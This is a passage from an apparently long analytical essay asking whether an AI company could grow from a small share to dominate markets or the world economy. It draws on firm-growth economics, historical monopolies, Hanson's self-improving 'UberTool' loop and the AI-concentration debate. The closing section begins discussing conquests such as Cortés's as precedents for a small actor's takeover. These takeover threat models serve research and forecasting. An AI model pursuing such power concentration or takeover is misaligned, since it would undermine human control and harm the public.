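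You and Bye then calculate that if AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will grow about a thousandfold in six years and equal today's world economy. They call this extrapolation very naive and "not really a reasonable forecast," and they leave open how AI revenue would translate into output. They use it to show that AI revenue growth must soon either slow or transform the economy. At the same rate, the leading AI companies would match the largest technology companies in one to two years. The trend combines the revenue of competing companies, so it would not make any one of them dominant.

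The figures can also support a very different forecast. Anthropic's logarithmic growth rate fell 57%, from 0.89 in the second quarter to 0.38 in the third. If it kept falling by 57% every quarter, revenue would level off at about $90 billion a year, less than a thousandth of world output. October's run rate was already close to that, so growth would have to stop almost immediately. Neither forecast is credible, but both fit some of the company's recent results, which is a reason not to extrapolate several years of growth from a few quarters.

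### What a broken record does to a base rate

Someone will eventually break the record for fastest-growing company even if nothing about growth has changed, so a new record is not surprising in itself. If ten equally promising companies start in random order, the last one has a one in ten chance of being the fastest. More companies also start every year, and rising output and prices make fixed revenue thresholds easier to reach.

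The first success among many cases changes the estimated base rate less than one might expect. If one of 300 comparable firms succeeds, the best estimate of the success rate is 0.3%, but any rate between about 0.01% and 1.8% is plausible. Before that success, any rate up to about 1% was plausible. The success shows that the outcome is possible but adds little information about how often to expect it. Epoch AI's list is even less informative about the rate, because its four companies are the successes from an unknown number of attempts.

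The size of the margin matters more. If a model of firm growth gives a result a one in a billion chance and it happens anyway, the model is probably wrong for that kind of firm. Anthropic multiplied its revenue by twelve in a year from a base of more than a billion dollars a quarter, and OpenAI tripled its run rate over about the same period. Two record-breaking firms in one industry point to a shared cause, most likely the technology they both sell, so a forecaster should now give leading AI companies a higher base rate for fast growth than companies in general. That cause also helped the closest rival, so the evidence is stronger that AI companies as a group can grow quickly than that one can leave the others behind.

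These records were also all set at a small scale compared with the world economy. Walmart, one of the world's largest companies by sales, takes in around $700 billion a year, less than 1% of world output even before subtracting what it pays its suppliers. No company has ever grown from that size to half of world output, so there are no past successes from which to estimate a base rate for that part of the rise.

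## Whether more productive firms displace the others

A firm that gets more output than its rivals from the same workers, machines and materials has lower costs. It can undercut them on price, or charge the same prices and invest the extra profit. Most theories of competition therefore predict that it will grow at their expense, which economists call market selection. If selection is fast, a newcomer with a better method needs little else to become dominant.

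### How far apart firms are

*Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson, 2004) used 1977 census data on about 200,000 plants in 443 narrowly defined US manufacturing industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of total factor productivity made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured labor, capital and materials. The ratio was more than four to one for value added per worker, which also depends on how much machinery each worker has.

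Census data usually record a plant's revenue rather than its physical output, so a plant that charges high prices because it has little competition looks more productive than it is. But correcting for this widens the productivity gaps between plants, because efficient plants tend to charge less. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found productivity ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

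These gaps last for years, but individual plants' leads shrink. According to Syverson's survey, 60 to 80% of a plant's lead in one year typically remains the next, so half of it disappears in roughly one and a half to three years. In the earlier calculation, a newcomer that started with 1% of a market and at first tripled yearly levelled off at 18% when its growth advantage halved every two years. The yearly figures probably exaggerate how fast true leads fade, because part of any unusually good year is measurement error.

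The productivity gap between plants in the same industry has grown, on average, in US manufacturing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024) covers 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 1987, the plant at the 75th percentile made 2.3 times as much per hour of work as the plant at the 25th. By 2021 it made 2.6 times as much. The more productive plants have not driven out the rest, though some less productive plants may be closing and being replaced by new ones that are also less productive.

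### Where an industry's productivity growth comes from

One way to test selection is to split an industry's productivity growth into the part that comes from plants improving and the part that comes from market share moving between them. An industry's productivity P is the average of its plants' productivities p, weighted by their shares s. For plants that survive the whole period, the change is

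ΔP = Σ s·Δp + Σ (p − P)·Δs + Σ Δp·Δs

where s, p and P are the values at the start. The first sum is improvement within plants. The second is share moving toward plants that were already better than average. The third is positive when the plants that improve also gain share.

Suppose two plants each do half of an industry's work, one making 20 units an hour and the other 10, for an average of 15. The better plant then improves to 22 and its share of the work rises to 60%, which raises the average to 17.2. Of this 2.2-unit gain, 1.0 comes from improvement within the plant, 1.0 from work shifting to the plant that was already better, and 0.2 from the extra work being done at the improved rate.

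Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied this method to US manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987, when total factor productivity in the average industry rose by about 10%. They also tried a version less sensitive to data errors, which uses each plant's average share over the period.

| Source of productivity growth | Starting shares | Average shares |
|---|---|---|
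| Improvement within surviving plants | 48% | 65% |
| Share moving to plants that were already better | −8% | 10% |
| Improving plants also gaining share | 34% | included above |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

Market share shifted considerably over these ten years. Growing and new plants expanded manufacturing output by 49%, while shrinking and closing plants reduced it by 34%. Most of this shift was between plants in the same narrow industry. But plants that were more productive at the start gained little share. The plants that gained share were mostly ones that became more productive during the decade.

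Entry and exit contributed about a quarter of the growth under both methods. Foster and colleagues found that this contribution is larger over longer periods, as weak entrants close and the survivors learn. A newcomer with a better method can therefore displace others, but the effect on an industry takes about a decade to become large.

The other shares depend heavily on the method. For the recession-hit years from 1977 to 1982, the first version gives improvement within plants a negative contribution when productivity is measured as total factor productivity, but a contribution of more than 100% when it is measured as output per hour. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* proposes another method and applies it to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000. It finds that shifts in market share between surviving firms mattered much more than the usual methods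 suggest. Slovenia was then a young market economy, so it may have had more inefficient firms to replace.

### Whether productivity predicts growth

A more direct test is whether more productive firms grow faster. *Corporate performances and market selection*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, applies this test to French and Italian manufacturers with at least 20 employees, using data from about 1990 to 2004. A firm's productivity relative to its industry typically explained less than 5% of the variation in sales growth. Averaging over periods of four or five years, to give selection more time, did not strengthen the link.

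Productive firms were clearly more profitable, but profitability explained only about 5% of the variation in growth. So the usual theory, in which efficient firms earn more, invest more and grow more, seems to fail at the link from profit to growth. Either profitable firms did not try to expand much, or something other than money held them back.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, extended the test to 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the US from 2000 to 2007. They related a firm's sales growth to its productivity in both the current and the previous year:

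growth = 0.2 × productivity this year − 0.2 × productivity last year + other factors

Productivity is in logarithms here, and the coefficients are rounded medians across industries. The coefficients are almost equal and opposite, so they nearly cancel for a firm whose productivity stays the same, however high it is. Faster growth is associated with a rise in productivity. Together, the productivity measures explained 14 to 19% of the variation in growth in the median industry, depending on the country, and changes in productivity accounted for almost all of that.

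This is more than Bottazzi and colleagues found, but it may overstate the effect of efficiency, because a firm that wins a large order sells more with the same staff, which raises both its sales and its measured productivity. Dosi and colleagues also expected that factors left out of the analysis, such as research spending, would make the link look stronger than it is. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the US than in France and Germany, although the first two have a reputation for freer markets. It was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

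Both studies also understate selection because they mostly compare firms that stay in business. Syverson reports that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry economists have examined. Markets seem better at closing the worst firms than at enlarging the best ones, though the latter matters more for a newcomer that hopes to dominate.

The tendency of more productive firms to displace others may have weakened over time. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) examined why American jobs move between businesses less than they used to. It found that businesses were adjusting their employment less in response to changes in their productivity, even though those changes had become more varied. A 2018 version of the study (Decker and colleagues) found that the response of young high-tech firms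 after 2000 was only half to two thirds of its 1990s peak. A base rate from the 1990s would therefore be too optimistic for a later high-tech start-up.

Selection appears even weaker in poorer countries. Hsieh and Klenow treated the wide productivity gaps between plants in China and India as a sign of misallocation, meaning that labor and capital stay in plants that use them badly. In a 2014 study, they found that plants in India and Mexico also grow much less as they age than American plants do. What keeps good firms small therefore depends partly on the country.

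### Why better firms grow slowly, and whether software would

Hiring, training and building all take time, so a firm cannot use a better method everywhere at once. An AI company can copy a trained model in far less time than it takes to train a person. Anthropic could hardly have grown as fast as it did in early 2026 if it had needed to hire skilled employees at the same rate. But every copy needs computing power to run, so the time it takes to build computing capacity still limits how fast such a company can grow.

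Customers may also stay with a less efficient supplier. Syverson's example is name-brand bleach, which sells for more than chemically identical unbranded bleach. Personal relationships and differences in service have the same effect. He found that in industries where customers could switch producers more easily, productivity gaps were narrower and the typical plant was more productive. Buyers of AI seem to switch easily, judging by how quickly Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Cautious users such as hospitals are slower, but a newcomer that uses its AI internally does not need them as customers.

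Distance protects unproductive makers of heavy or perishable goods. An efficient ice plant can't take customers from a plant several hundred miles away, even though their ice is much the same. In a study of ready-mixed concrete, Syverson found that areas with denser demand, and so more plants close together, had fewer very unproductive plants. Software can be delivered anywhere at almost no cost, so distance would not protect software makers from a more productive newcomer, but it would still protect concrete makers unless the newcomer built plants in each area.

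Small firms often have trouble raising money, but this doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to their growth. If it were, highly profitable firms should grow much faster than others, and Bottazzi and colleagues found that they grow only slightly faster. An AI newcomer needs far more capital than most start-ups, so a lack of money could limit its growth more than the average manufacturer's. Investors have so far supplied enormous sums to the leading AI companies, but they might be less willing to fund an unknown team that keeps its results secret.

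A firm that grows fast can lose efficiency because its managers can absorb only so many new people and projects at a time. Economists call this the Penrose effect. Dosi and colleagues found no sign that fast growth lowered a firm's later productivity. Where past growth made a difference, later productivity was higher. But few firms in their sample were growing as fast as a newcomer would have to grow to become dominant, so the effect could still appear at extreme speeds. Copies of an AI system could supervise other copies, which would relieve the shortage of managers. But the copies would share the same faults, so a mistake that one manager would make in one department could occur in all of them.

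Finally, established firms can respond to competition by becoming more productive themselves. In the American steel industry of the 1970s and 1980s, small and efficient "mini-mills" took business from the large traditional mills. According to Foster and colleagues, many existing plants then cut staff and installed new equipment. The average steelworker worked in a plant with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Improvement within surviving plants accounted for 93% of the industry's growth in output per hour between 1977 and 1987.

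This obstacle could be worse for a newcomer made of software, unless it keeps its model secure and private. A rival that stole or distilled the model could catch up much faster than a steel company can refit its mills.

### How long leaders keep their place

If selection is weak, market leaders should stay on top for a long time. To judge what counts as long, Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, calculated how long leaders would last through luck alone. His benchmark is a random walk, in which the gap between the two largest firms is equally likely to widen or narrow each year, whatever happened before.

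Under this benchmark, leaders last longer than most people would guess. Suppose the leader is ahead by 10 percentage points, and the gap changes by a random amount each year with a standard deviation of 2 points. The second firm has only about a one in four chance of catching up within twenty years, even though neither firm is better than the other. Staying ahead for a long time is therefore weak evidence that a leader has any special ability.

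Sutton compared the benchmark with yearly market shares in 45 Japanese industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s. Mergers were rare in these industries, so nearly all changes in share came from competition. Within 15 years, the second-largest firm had overtaken the leader in 11 industries. The benchmark predicted 14.7, with a 95% range from 9.4 to 18.9, so luck alone could explain this result. With other starting years, the number of overtakings fell below the range in two of four cases.

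He then looked at 18 industries in which the two firms had already changed places once. If neither firm had a lasting advantage, they should have changed places again in the second half of the remaining years in nine of the 18 industries. They did so in five, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that leaders in at least some industries stay ahead longer than the benchmark predicts.

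No newly entered firm overtook the leader in any of the 45 industries during the period. With so few industries, this rules out only overtaking rates above about 6% per industry over roughly two decades. These were also established industries with long, consistent records. New markets, where no firm has yet built a large lead, could be much easier to take.

### What a twofold advantage buys

Suppose a newcomer is 1.92 times as productive as its rivals, the gap between Syverson's good and bad plants. If its rivals spend $100 to make a product, the newcomer spends about $52. If it needs $100 of equipment for each unit of yearly output and reinvests all its profits, then by Peterka's formula its growth rate exceeds its rivals' by 0.48 a year. It would go from 1% of the market to half in less than ten years.

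Dosi and colleagues' estimates imply a much smaller effect. A firm with 1% of the market that doubled its productivity would sell about 15% more than otherwise that year, raising its share to about 1.15%. It would gain almost nothing afterward, even if it kept its lead. This calculation assumes that a statistical association is causal, and some firms do far better than the average it describes. Still, comparing this barely noticeable gain with dominance in ten years shows how little of its potential advantage the typical firm turns into growth.

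The same estimates would give a firm a thousand times as productive as its rivals a share of about 4%. That is not believable, because the estimates come from firms that differ by a few times in productivity, and some of the obstacles that protect weaker firms at that scale do not grow with the productivity gap. Suppose a local plant makes a bag of ice for $2, and a distant plant makes it for $1 but has to spend $1.50 on delivery. The local plant keeps its customers because the distant plant's ice costs $2.50 delivered. If the distant plant is instead a thousand times as productive as the local one, its ice costs a fifth of a cent to make and just over $1.50 delivered, and the local plant loses its customers.

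A thousandfold advantage in one activity may still be a small advantage overall. If design work makes up 20% of a product's cost, a newcomer that does this work a thousand times more cheaply cuts the total cost by just under 20%, which makes it only about 1.25 times as productive as its rivals. That gap is well within the range these studies cover, so their evidence of slow selection applies to it. The studies include no firm that was a thousand times better at every part of making and delivering its product.

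## Companies that came to dominate a market

The average productive firm gains market share slowly, but a few companies have grown from a small share to more than half of a market within ten years.

| Company and market | Starting share | Peak share | Years between | How the lead ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, US oil refining | 4 to 10% in 1870 | about 90% around 1880 | 10 | Rivals and new oil fields eroded it, then a court broke up the company in 1911 |
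| Ford, US cars | about 10% in 1908 | about 55% in 1921 | 13 | General Motors first passed it in 1927 |
| Google Chrome, web browsing worldwide | 0% in 2008 | about two thirds around 2020 | 12 | Chrome still leads |
| MySpace, US visits to social networks | 0% in 2003 | about three quarters around 2006 | 3 | Facebook passed it in 2009 |

Standard Oil, Ford and Chrome rose at similar speeds. The log-odds of Standard Oil's market share rose by 0.44 to 0.54 a year in the 1870s, depending on its true starting share. Ford's rose by about 0.37 a year until it had half of the market in 1914, and Chrome's by a little under 0.6 a year until it had half around 2016. Detergent displaced soap at about the same pace. In Hanson's scenario, where the project's odds double every week, the log-odds rise by 36 a year. We can't tell from the four historical cases how often a newcomer rises this fast, because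 all four succeeded.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, puts its share of US refining that year at 10%. Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, says its share of the petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. Standard had no great advantage in the refining process. A refinery much smaller than Standard's could be efficient, and most of the industry's growth around 1870 came from new firms.

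Standard's advantage came from the railroads that carried its oil. In late 1871 the railroads planned the South Improvement Company, which would end their price wars by giving each railroad a fixed share of the oil traffic. One leading refiner in each refining center would steer its shipments to keep the railroads to their quotas, and would get discounts in return. *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane 2012) illustrates the terms with a posted rate of $2 a barrel. The favored refiner would get back 50 cents on each barrel it shipped and another 50 cents on each barrel shipped by outside refiners. If the outsiders shipped as much oil as the favored refiner, the favored refiner would pay a net $1 a barrel while they paid $2.

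Oil producers resisted so violently that the railroads never put the plan into effect. But for a few months Cleveland's other refiners expected it to ruin them, and Rockefeller offered to buy them out. In 1871 and 1872 Standard acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. It then merged secretly with the favored refiners in other cities. By then it was large enough to demand discounts without the plan, and it used the discounts to buy most of the remaining refiners, more than a hundred in all by McGee's count.

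Historians still argue about how much of this was due to efficiency. Standard's defenders say the railroads were paying for real savings. By one early account, a guarantee of 60 carloads a day let the Lake Shore Railroad run whole trains of oil and cut the round trip from Cleveland to New York from 30 days to ten, so it needed a third as much equipment. Crane accepts that such savings existed but finds no evidence that the discounts were proportional to them. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads were paying Standard to police their cartel. They note that firms outside a cartel usually profit by undercutting it, so the Cleveland refiners had little reason to sell their businesses cheaply unless they expected to pay more for shipping. Priest (2012), in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, finds none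 of the existing accounts fully satisfactory.

On either account, Standard rose faster by buying refineries than it could have by building them, because each purchase added to its share and removed a competitor at the same time. Other industries copied the method. According to Lamoreaux, about 1,800 US firms merged into nearly 160 combinations between 1896 and 1904. About half of the combinations started with more than 40% of their market, and about a third with more than 70%.

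New oil fields and new rivals had already cut Standard Oil's share of refining to below 70% by the time the Supreme Court broke it up.

### Ford, Chrome and MySpace

Ford grew by making a cheaper car. It introduced the Model T in 1908 at $850, and in 1913 it began using a moving assembly line, which cut the time to assemble a chassis from about twelve hours to an hour and a half. By the mid-1920s the cheapest version cost less than $300. Each price cut brought in buyers who could not afford a car before, and the extra sales paid for more specialized machinery.

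Ford's machinery could make only the Model T. General Motors, which had about an eighth of the market in 1921, offered a range of brands at different prices, new models every year, and loans to pay for them. Buyers who already owned a Model T wanted something better. When Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927, it had to close its main factories for months to refit them. It briefly regained the lead with its next model, but General Motors was ahead again by 1931 and stayed there for decades.

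Google was already a large company when it entered the browser market with Chrome in 2008, as IBM was when it entered the mainframe market. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about two thirds of the browser market at the time. Chrome was fast and free, but other fast, free browsers never became nearly as popular. Google could also advertise Chrome on the world's most visited web page and later install it on phones that ran its Android software.

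MySpace grew faster than any of these companies and declined almost as quickly. It opened in 2003 and within three years had most of the US traffic to social networks. News Corporation bought its parent company in 2005 for $580 million. Facebook, which began as a site for college students, let everyone join in 2006 and had more US visitors than MySpace by 2009. News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million. MySpace could grow quickly, and Facebook could then replace it, because a social network costs little to start and nothing to join.

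### How a lead can feed on itself

In some markets, a larger share makes further gains easier, an effect economists call increasing returns. A constant growth gap is the simplest assumption, but it leaves out this effect, which has three main sources.

Scale economies arise when a firm spreads a fixed cost over more sales. If a program costs $1 billion to write and $1 per customer to deliver, a firm with 100 million customers spends $11 on each, and a firm with a billion customers spends $2. When one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could, economists call the market a natural monopoly.

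Learning by doing lowers costs as a firm gains experience. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright found that each time a factory doubled the total number of airplanes it had built, the labor needed per plane fell by about 20%. At that rate, a firm that has built eight times as many planes as its rival has doubled its total three more times, so it needs 0.8³, or about 51%, as much labor per plane. The advantage is smaller if the rival can hire the leader's engineers and learn from them.

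Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that customers' expectations can decide which firm wins. Suppose a messaging service is worth $50 to each user plus $1 for every million people on it. With 40 million users, it is worth $90. A better service, worth $70 plus the same $1 per million, would be worth $110 if everyone expected those 40 million users to move to it. If everyone expected it to stay empty, it would be worth only $70 and would lose. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with others, because rivals would then share the advantage.

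Increasing returns help the firm that is already ahead, which in an established market is usually the incumbent. Suppose two otherwise equal firms share a market, and the gap between their growth rates is half the difference between their shares. A newcomer with 10% of the market then has a growth rate 0.4 a year lower than that of the incumbent with 90%. To gain share, it needs a better product or outside money that more than makes up this difference. Once its share passes 50%, increasing returns help it instead. They therefore help newcomers mainly in young markets, where no firm has a large lead yet.

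### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In a young market, luck can settle which technology wins. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time and choose once. Half of the customers are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half, type S, prefer B. They arrive in random order. Both types also value a technology more if it already has many users. With illustrative numbers, where n_A and n_B are the users so far:

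| Customer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 100 + 10 × n_A | 75 + 10 × n_B |
| Type S | 75 + 10 × n_A | 100 + 10 × n_B |

At first everyone buys what they naturally prefer. But once A is three users ahead, its larger network is worth $30 more, which outweighs the $25 by which an S customer prefers B. From then on both types buy A. The market locks in to B in the same way if B gets three users ahead. One possible run goes like this:

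| Arrival | Type | Buys | Users of A | Users of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | S | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | S | B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | R | A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | R | A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | R | A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | R | A | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | S | A | 6 | 2 | 4 |

After a thousand customers, A has 998 users and B still has two. B would have won if customers five, six and seven had been of type S, although neither technology is better. Each has an even chance of winning before the first customer arrives. If A makes the first sale, its chance rises to two thirds, and a lead of two raises it to five sixths.

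With these numbers, the market locks in after nine customers on average. If each user added only 10 cents to a technology's value, one technology would need a lead of 251 customers, and lock-in would take about 63,000 customers on average. Without a network effect, the two technologies would continue to share the market about equally.

Arthur's model is a good guide to how a small lead can grow, but not to how long a large lead will last. In the model, customers never switch, neither technology's owner cuts its price to win early buyers, and no third technology appears. MySpace's users did switch to Facebook, and many used both sites for a while.

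### Tools that improve tools

Hanson's imaginary UberTool Corp relies on a different kind of increasing returns, inside a single company. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, he describes a loop in which tool A helps engineers improve tool B, B helps them improve C, C helps with D, and D helps with A. If the loop is short and each link is strong, all the tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson thinks such bursts happen occasionally but usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

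Whether a burst runs out depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first round makes UberTool's team 22% more productive, which adds 0.2 to the natural logarithm of its productivity. If every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is 0.4 and the team levels off about 50% above where it started. If every round adds the same 0.2, the team becomes 10,000 times as productive after about 46 rounds. If every round adds 10% more than the last, it reaches that level in about 18. After only one or two rounds, the team would find it hard to tell which of these paths it was on.

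The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart published the plan behind it in 1962, when few people had used a computer, and the team's inventions were decades ahead of their time. But its tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that it would have done much better even if Engelbart could have seen a demonstration of modern software. He argues that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. Hanson agrees that small teams have sometimes gained outsized power suddenly, but he could not recall one that did so by improving its own tools.

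Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure by how much each success helped with the next and how quickly the team's output became an input to its own work. The second effect can be very weak even when the tools are excellent. If the mouse and hypertext had done a tenth of the team's work instantly, the team would have been only 11% faster, since people still had to do the rest. An AI that can do nearly all of the research would not have this limit. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss, but a company that runs thousands of copies of an AI may have something like a large community. Engelbart's laboratory is therefore good evidence against expecting much from tools that help human researchers, but weaker evidence about machines that replace them.

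### Whether markets have become more concentrated

The largest US companies have held a growing share of corporate assets for about a century. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024), Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann used tax statistics to measure this growth. The top 1% of corporations held about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in the late 2010s, while the share of the top 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose more in industries that spent more on research and information technology, which suggests that economies of scale were part of the cause.

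In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues found that the four largest firms' share of sales in the average US manufacturing industry rose from 38% to 43% between 1982 and 2012. In retail, it rose from 15% to 30%. They attribute this mainly to customers moving toward the most productive firms, which they call superstars. The increase in manufacturing is consistent with the evidence that productive firms gain share slowly, since four firms together gained only five percentage points in thirty years.

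Neither study shows single firms taking over. The top 0.1% of US corporations is several thousand companies, and they compete with one another.

### The dispute over AI

Foundation models, which are large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses, cost a lot to train and little to run. Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market for these models could "tip", as online platform markets did in the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits.

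Korinek and Vipra worry most about the cost of staying competitive. Spending on computing power for the leading models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI, which leaves $100 billion after running costs. If a competitive model costs $10 billion a year to develop, the market can support ten developers. If it costs $50 billion, the market can support two. They note that the market is growing too, and they do not predict whether it will grow faster than development costs. In the first eight months of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run-rate revenue more than tripled, so the market has at least not fallen far behind those costs.

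Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", similar to UberTool, in which a company with a better model for its own use can develop the next one faster. The effect was modest in 2024, when AI wrote about a quarter of Google's new code, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If progress does not get harder too quickly, the leader could keep widening its lead until nobody can catch up.

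So far, other AI developers have caught up with OpenAI. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first circulated their study, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had better models than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's newest model beat Google's only 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

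In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that this will continue. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. A model slightly worse than the best is also much cheaper to train, because small gains in quality take large amounts of computing power. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, although critics point out that this figure excludes the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a leading company can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that last year's free models can't do.

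They also think network effects are weak, since people don't choose a chatbot based on what their friends use. Data from users matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practice on problems with checkable answers. Korinek and Vipra mostly agree, as do Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), some of whom have advised Microsoft and other technology firms, in *Contested Ground*. Their paper also argues that a newcomer can undercut AI companies because they charge for their products, whereas it can't undercut a free search engine, and that many businesses buy from several AI companies at once.

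Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues instead that as long as developers improve AI mainly by making it bigger, the technology itself will lead to concentration, because the advantage goes to firms with the most capital, data and computing power. This conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's view less than it seems to, because Moggi describes control by a few large firms across the whole supply chain, including chips and data centers, while Goldstein and Salib deny that one firm will control the market for models. They set chips aside and accept that the chip market looks more concentrated. Both descriptions fit the market in late 2026, when three companies make the strongest public models.

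A fast follower six months behind the market leader can keep prices down for years, but it offers less protection against a takeover like the one in Hanson's scenario, where the entire rise takes six months.

AI may also affect competition among the companies that use it. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models an economy in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. For example, if AI costs $1 million to set up and saves 5% of a firm's costs, only firms with costs above $20 million will adopt it, and they take business from smaller ones. If the setup cost falls to $100,000, firms with costs above $2 million adopt it too and win some of that business back. Concentration in the model therefore rises until about 15% of firms use AI, and then falls. Firooz and colleagues put current US use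 at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall.

Data on job advertisements that ask for AI skills give some support for this. From 2010 to 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose about eight percentage points more in industries where the share of such advertisements rose one standard deviation more than elsewhere. From 2019 to 2025, the difference was close to zero. The change in direction is more believable than its exact timing, because 15% and 18% are close and the 15% depends on the model's assumptions.

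### Antitrust law and alliances against the leader

Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, in 1890, largely in response to Standard Oil and its imitators. The law does not forbid dominance. Werden, in *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2*, recounts that when a senator asked whether it would punish success through superior skill, the chairman of the committee that wrote it said no. Another senator gave buying up all of one's competitors as an example of what it would punish. The law thus targeted the way Standard became dominant but allowed the way Ford did. An AI company that wins customers with a better model, or uses the model only internally, may become dominant without breaking any antitrust law.

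The law was also slow to restrain Standard Oil, which dominated refining by about 1880. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered it to leave its trust, the legal arrangement that held its companies together, and it reorganized in New Jersey. The Supreme Court did not break it up until 1911. Money helped it in the meantime. Standard gave $250,000 to the Republican campaign fund in 1896, and the party boss who ran that fund had earlier warned Ohio's attorney general that suing the company was a great mistake. Courts have not become much faster. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024, and in 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell Chrome.

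Rivals can act sooner, but they struggle to stay united. The oil producers stopped the South Improvement scheme within months. The refiners' attempt to limit competition through a pool collapsed in 1872, and Rockefeller called such agreements "ropes of sand." When he offered to buy them out, each refiner had to decide alone whether to sell, and nearly all sold. Antitrust law can also hinder an alliance, because since 1911 courts have treated price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself but judged a single large company by its conduct.

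Companies can also weaken a leader without a formal alliance. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, gave away its Llama models, so anyone could build on them without paying OpenAI. According to Hanson, shared technical standards narrow a winner's lead, as do large ownership stakes between firms, because an owner loses less when the other firm wins. Microsoft, for example, had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024. Suppliers also gain when the leader has to buy from them.

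No company has extended its dominance from one market to most industries. Standard Oil expanded from refining into pipelines, drilling and retail sales, all parts of the oil business. Mergers around 1900 gave many industries a dominant firm within a few years, but it was a different firm in each industry. In 1955 General Motors made about half of all American cars, but its sales equaled only about 3% of US output, even before subtracting what it paid its suppliers. The East India Company used an army to gain power far beyond its trade.

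AI might be different because one model can work in every industry. Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do any mental work, the market for models would be the whole economy. But a company could sell to every industry without dominating them. In a scenario Goldstein and Salib sketch for 2045, four competing AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion, about 15 times Walmart's revenue today. Each company's revenue equals about 1.5% of that scenario's world output of $672 trillion.

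## Small forces that conquered large territories

An army can take land, money and workers by force, while a company has to persuade customers to switch or owners to sell. A few small armies have gained control of large territories within years. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, discussed three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to dispute the idea that an actor must be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it can take over the world.

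### Three conquests in the early 1500s

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* puts the Aztec Empire's population at roughly five million, though historians disagree. Cortés reached the island capital, Tenochtitlan, that November and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The governor of Cuba, who had not authorized the campaign, sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In mid-1520 the Aztecs drove him out of the capital, and his force suffered heavy losses. He came back with a large army of native allies, and the city fell in August 1521, little more than two years after his landing.

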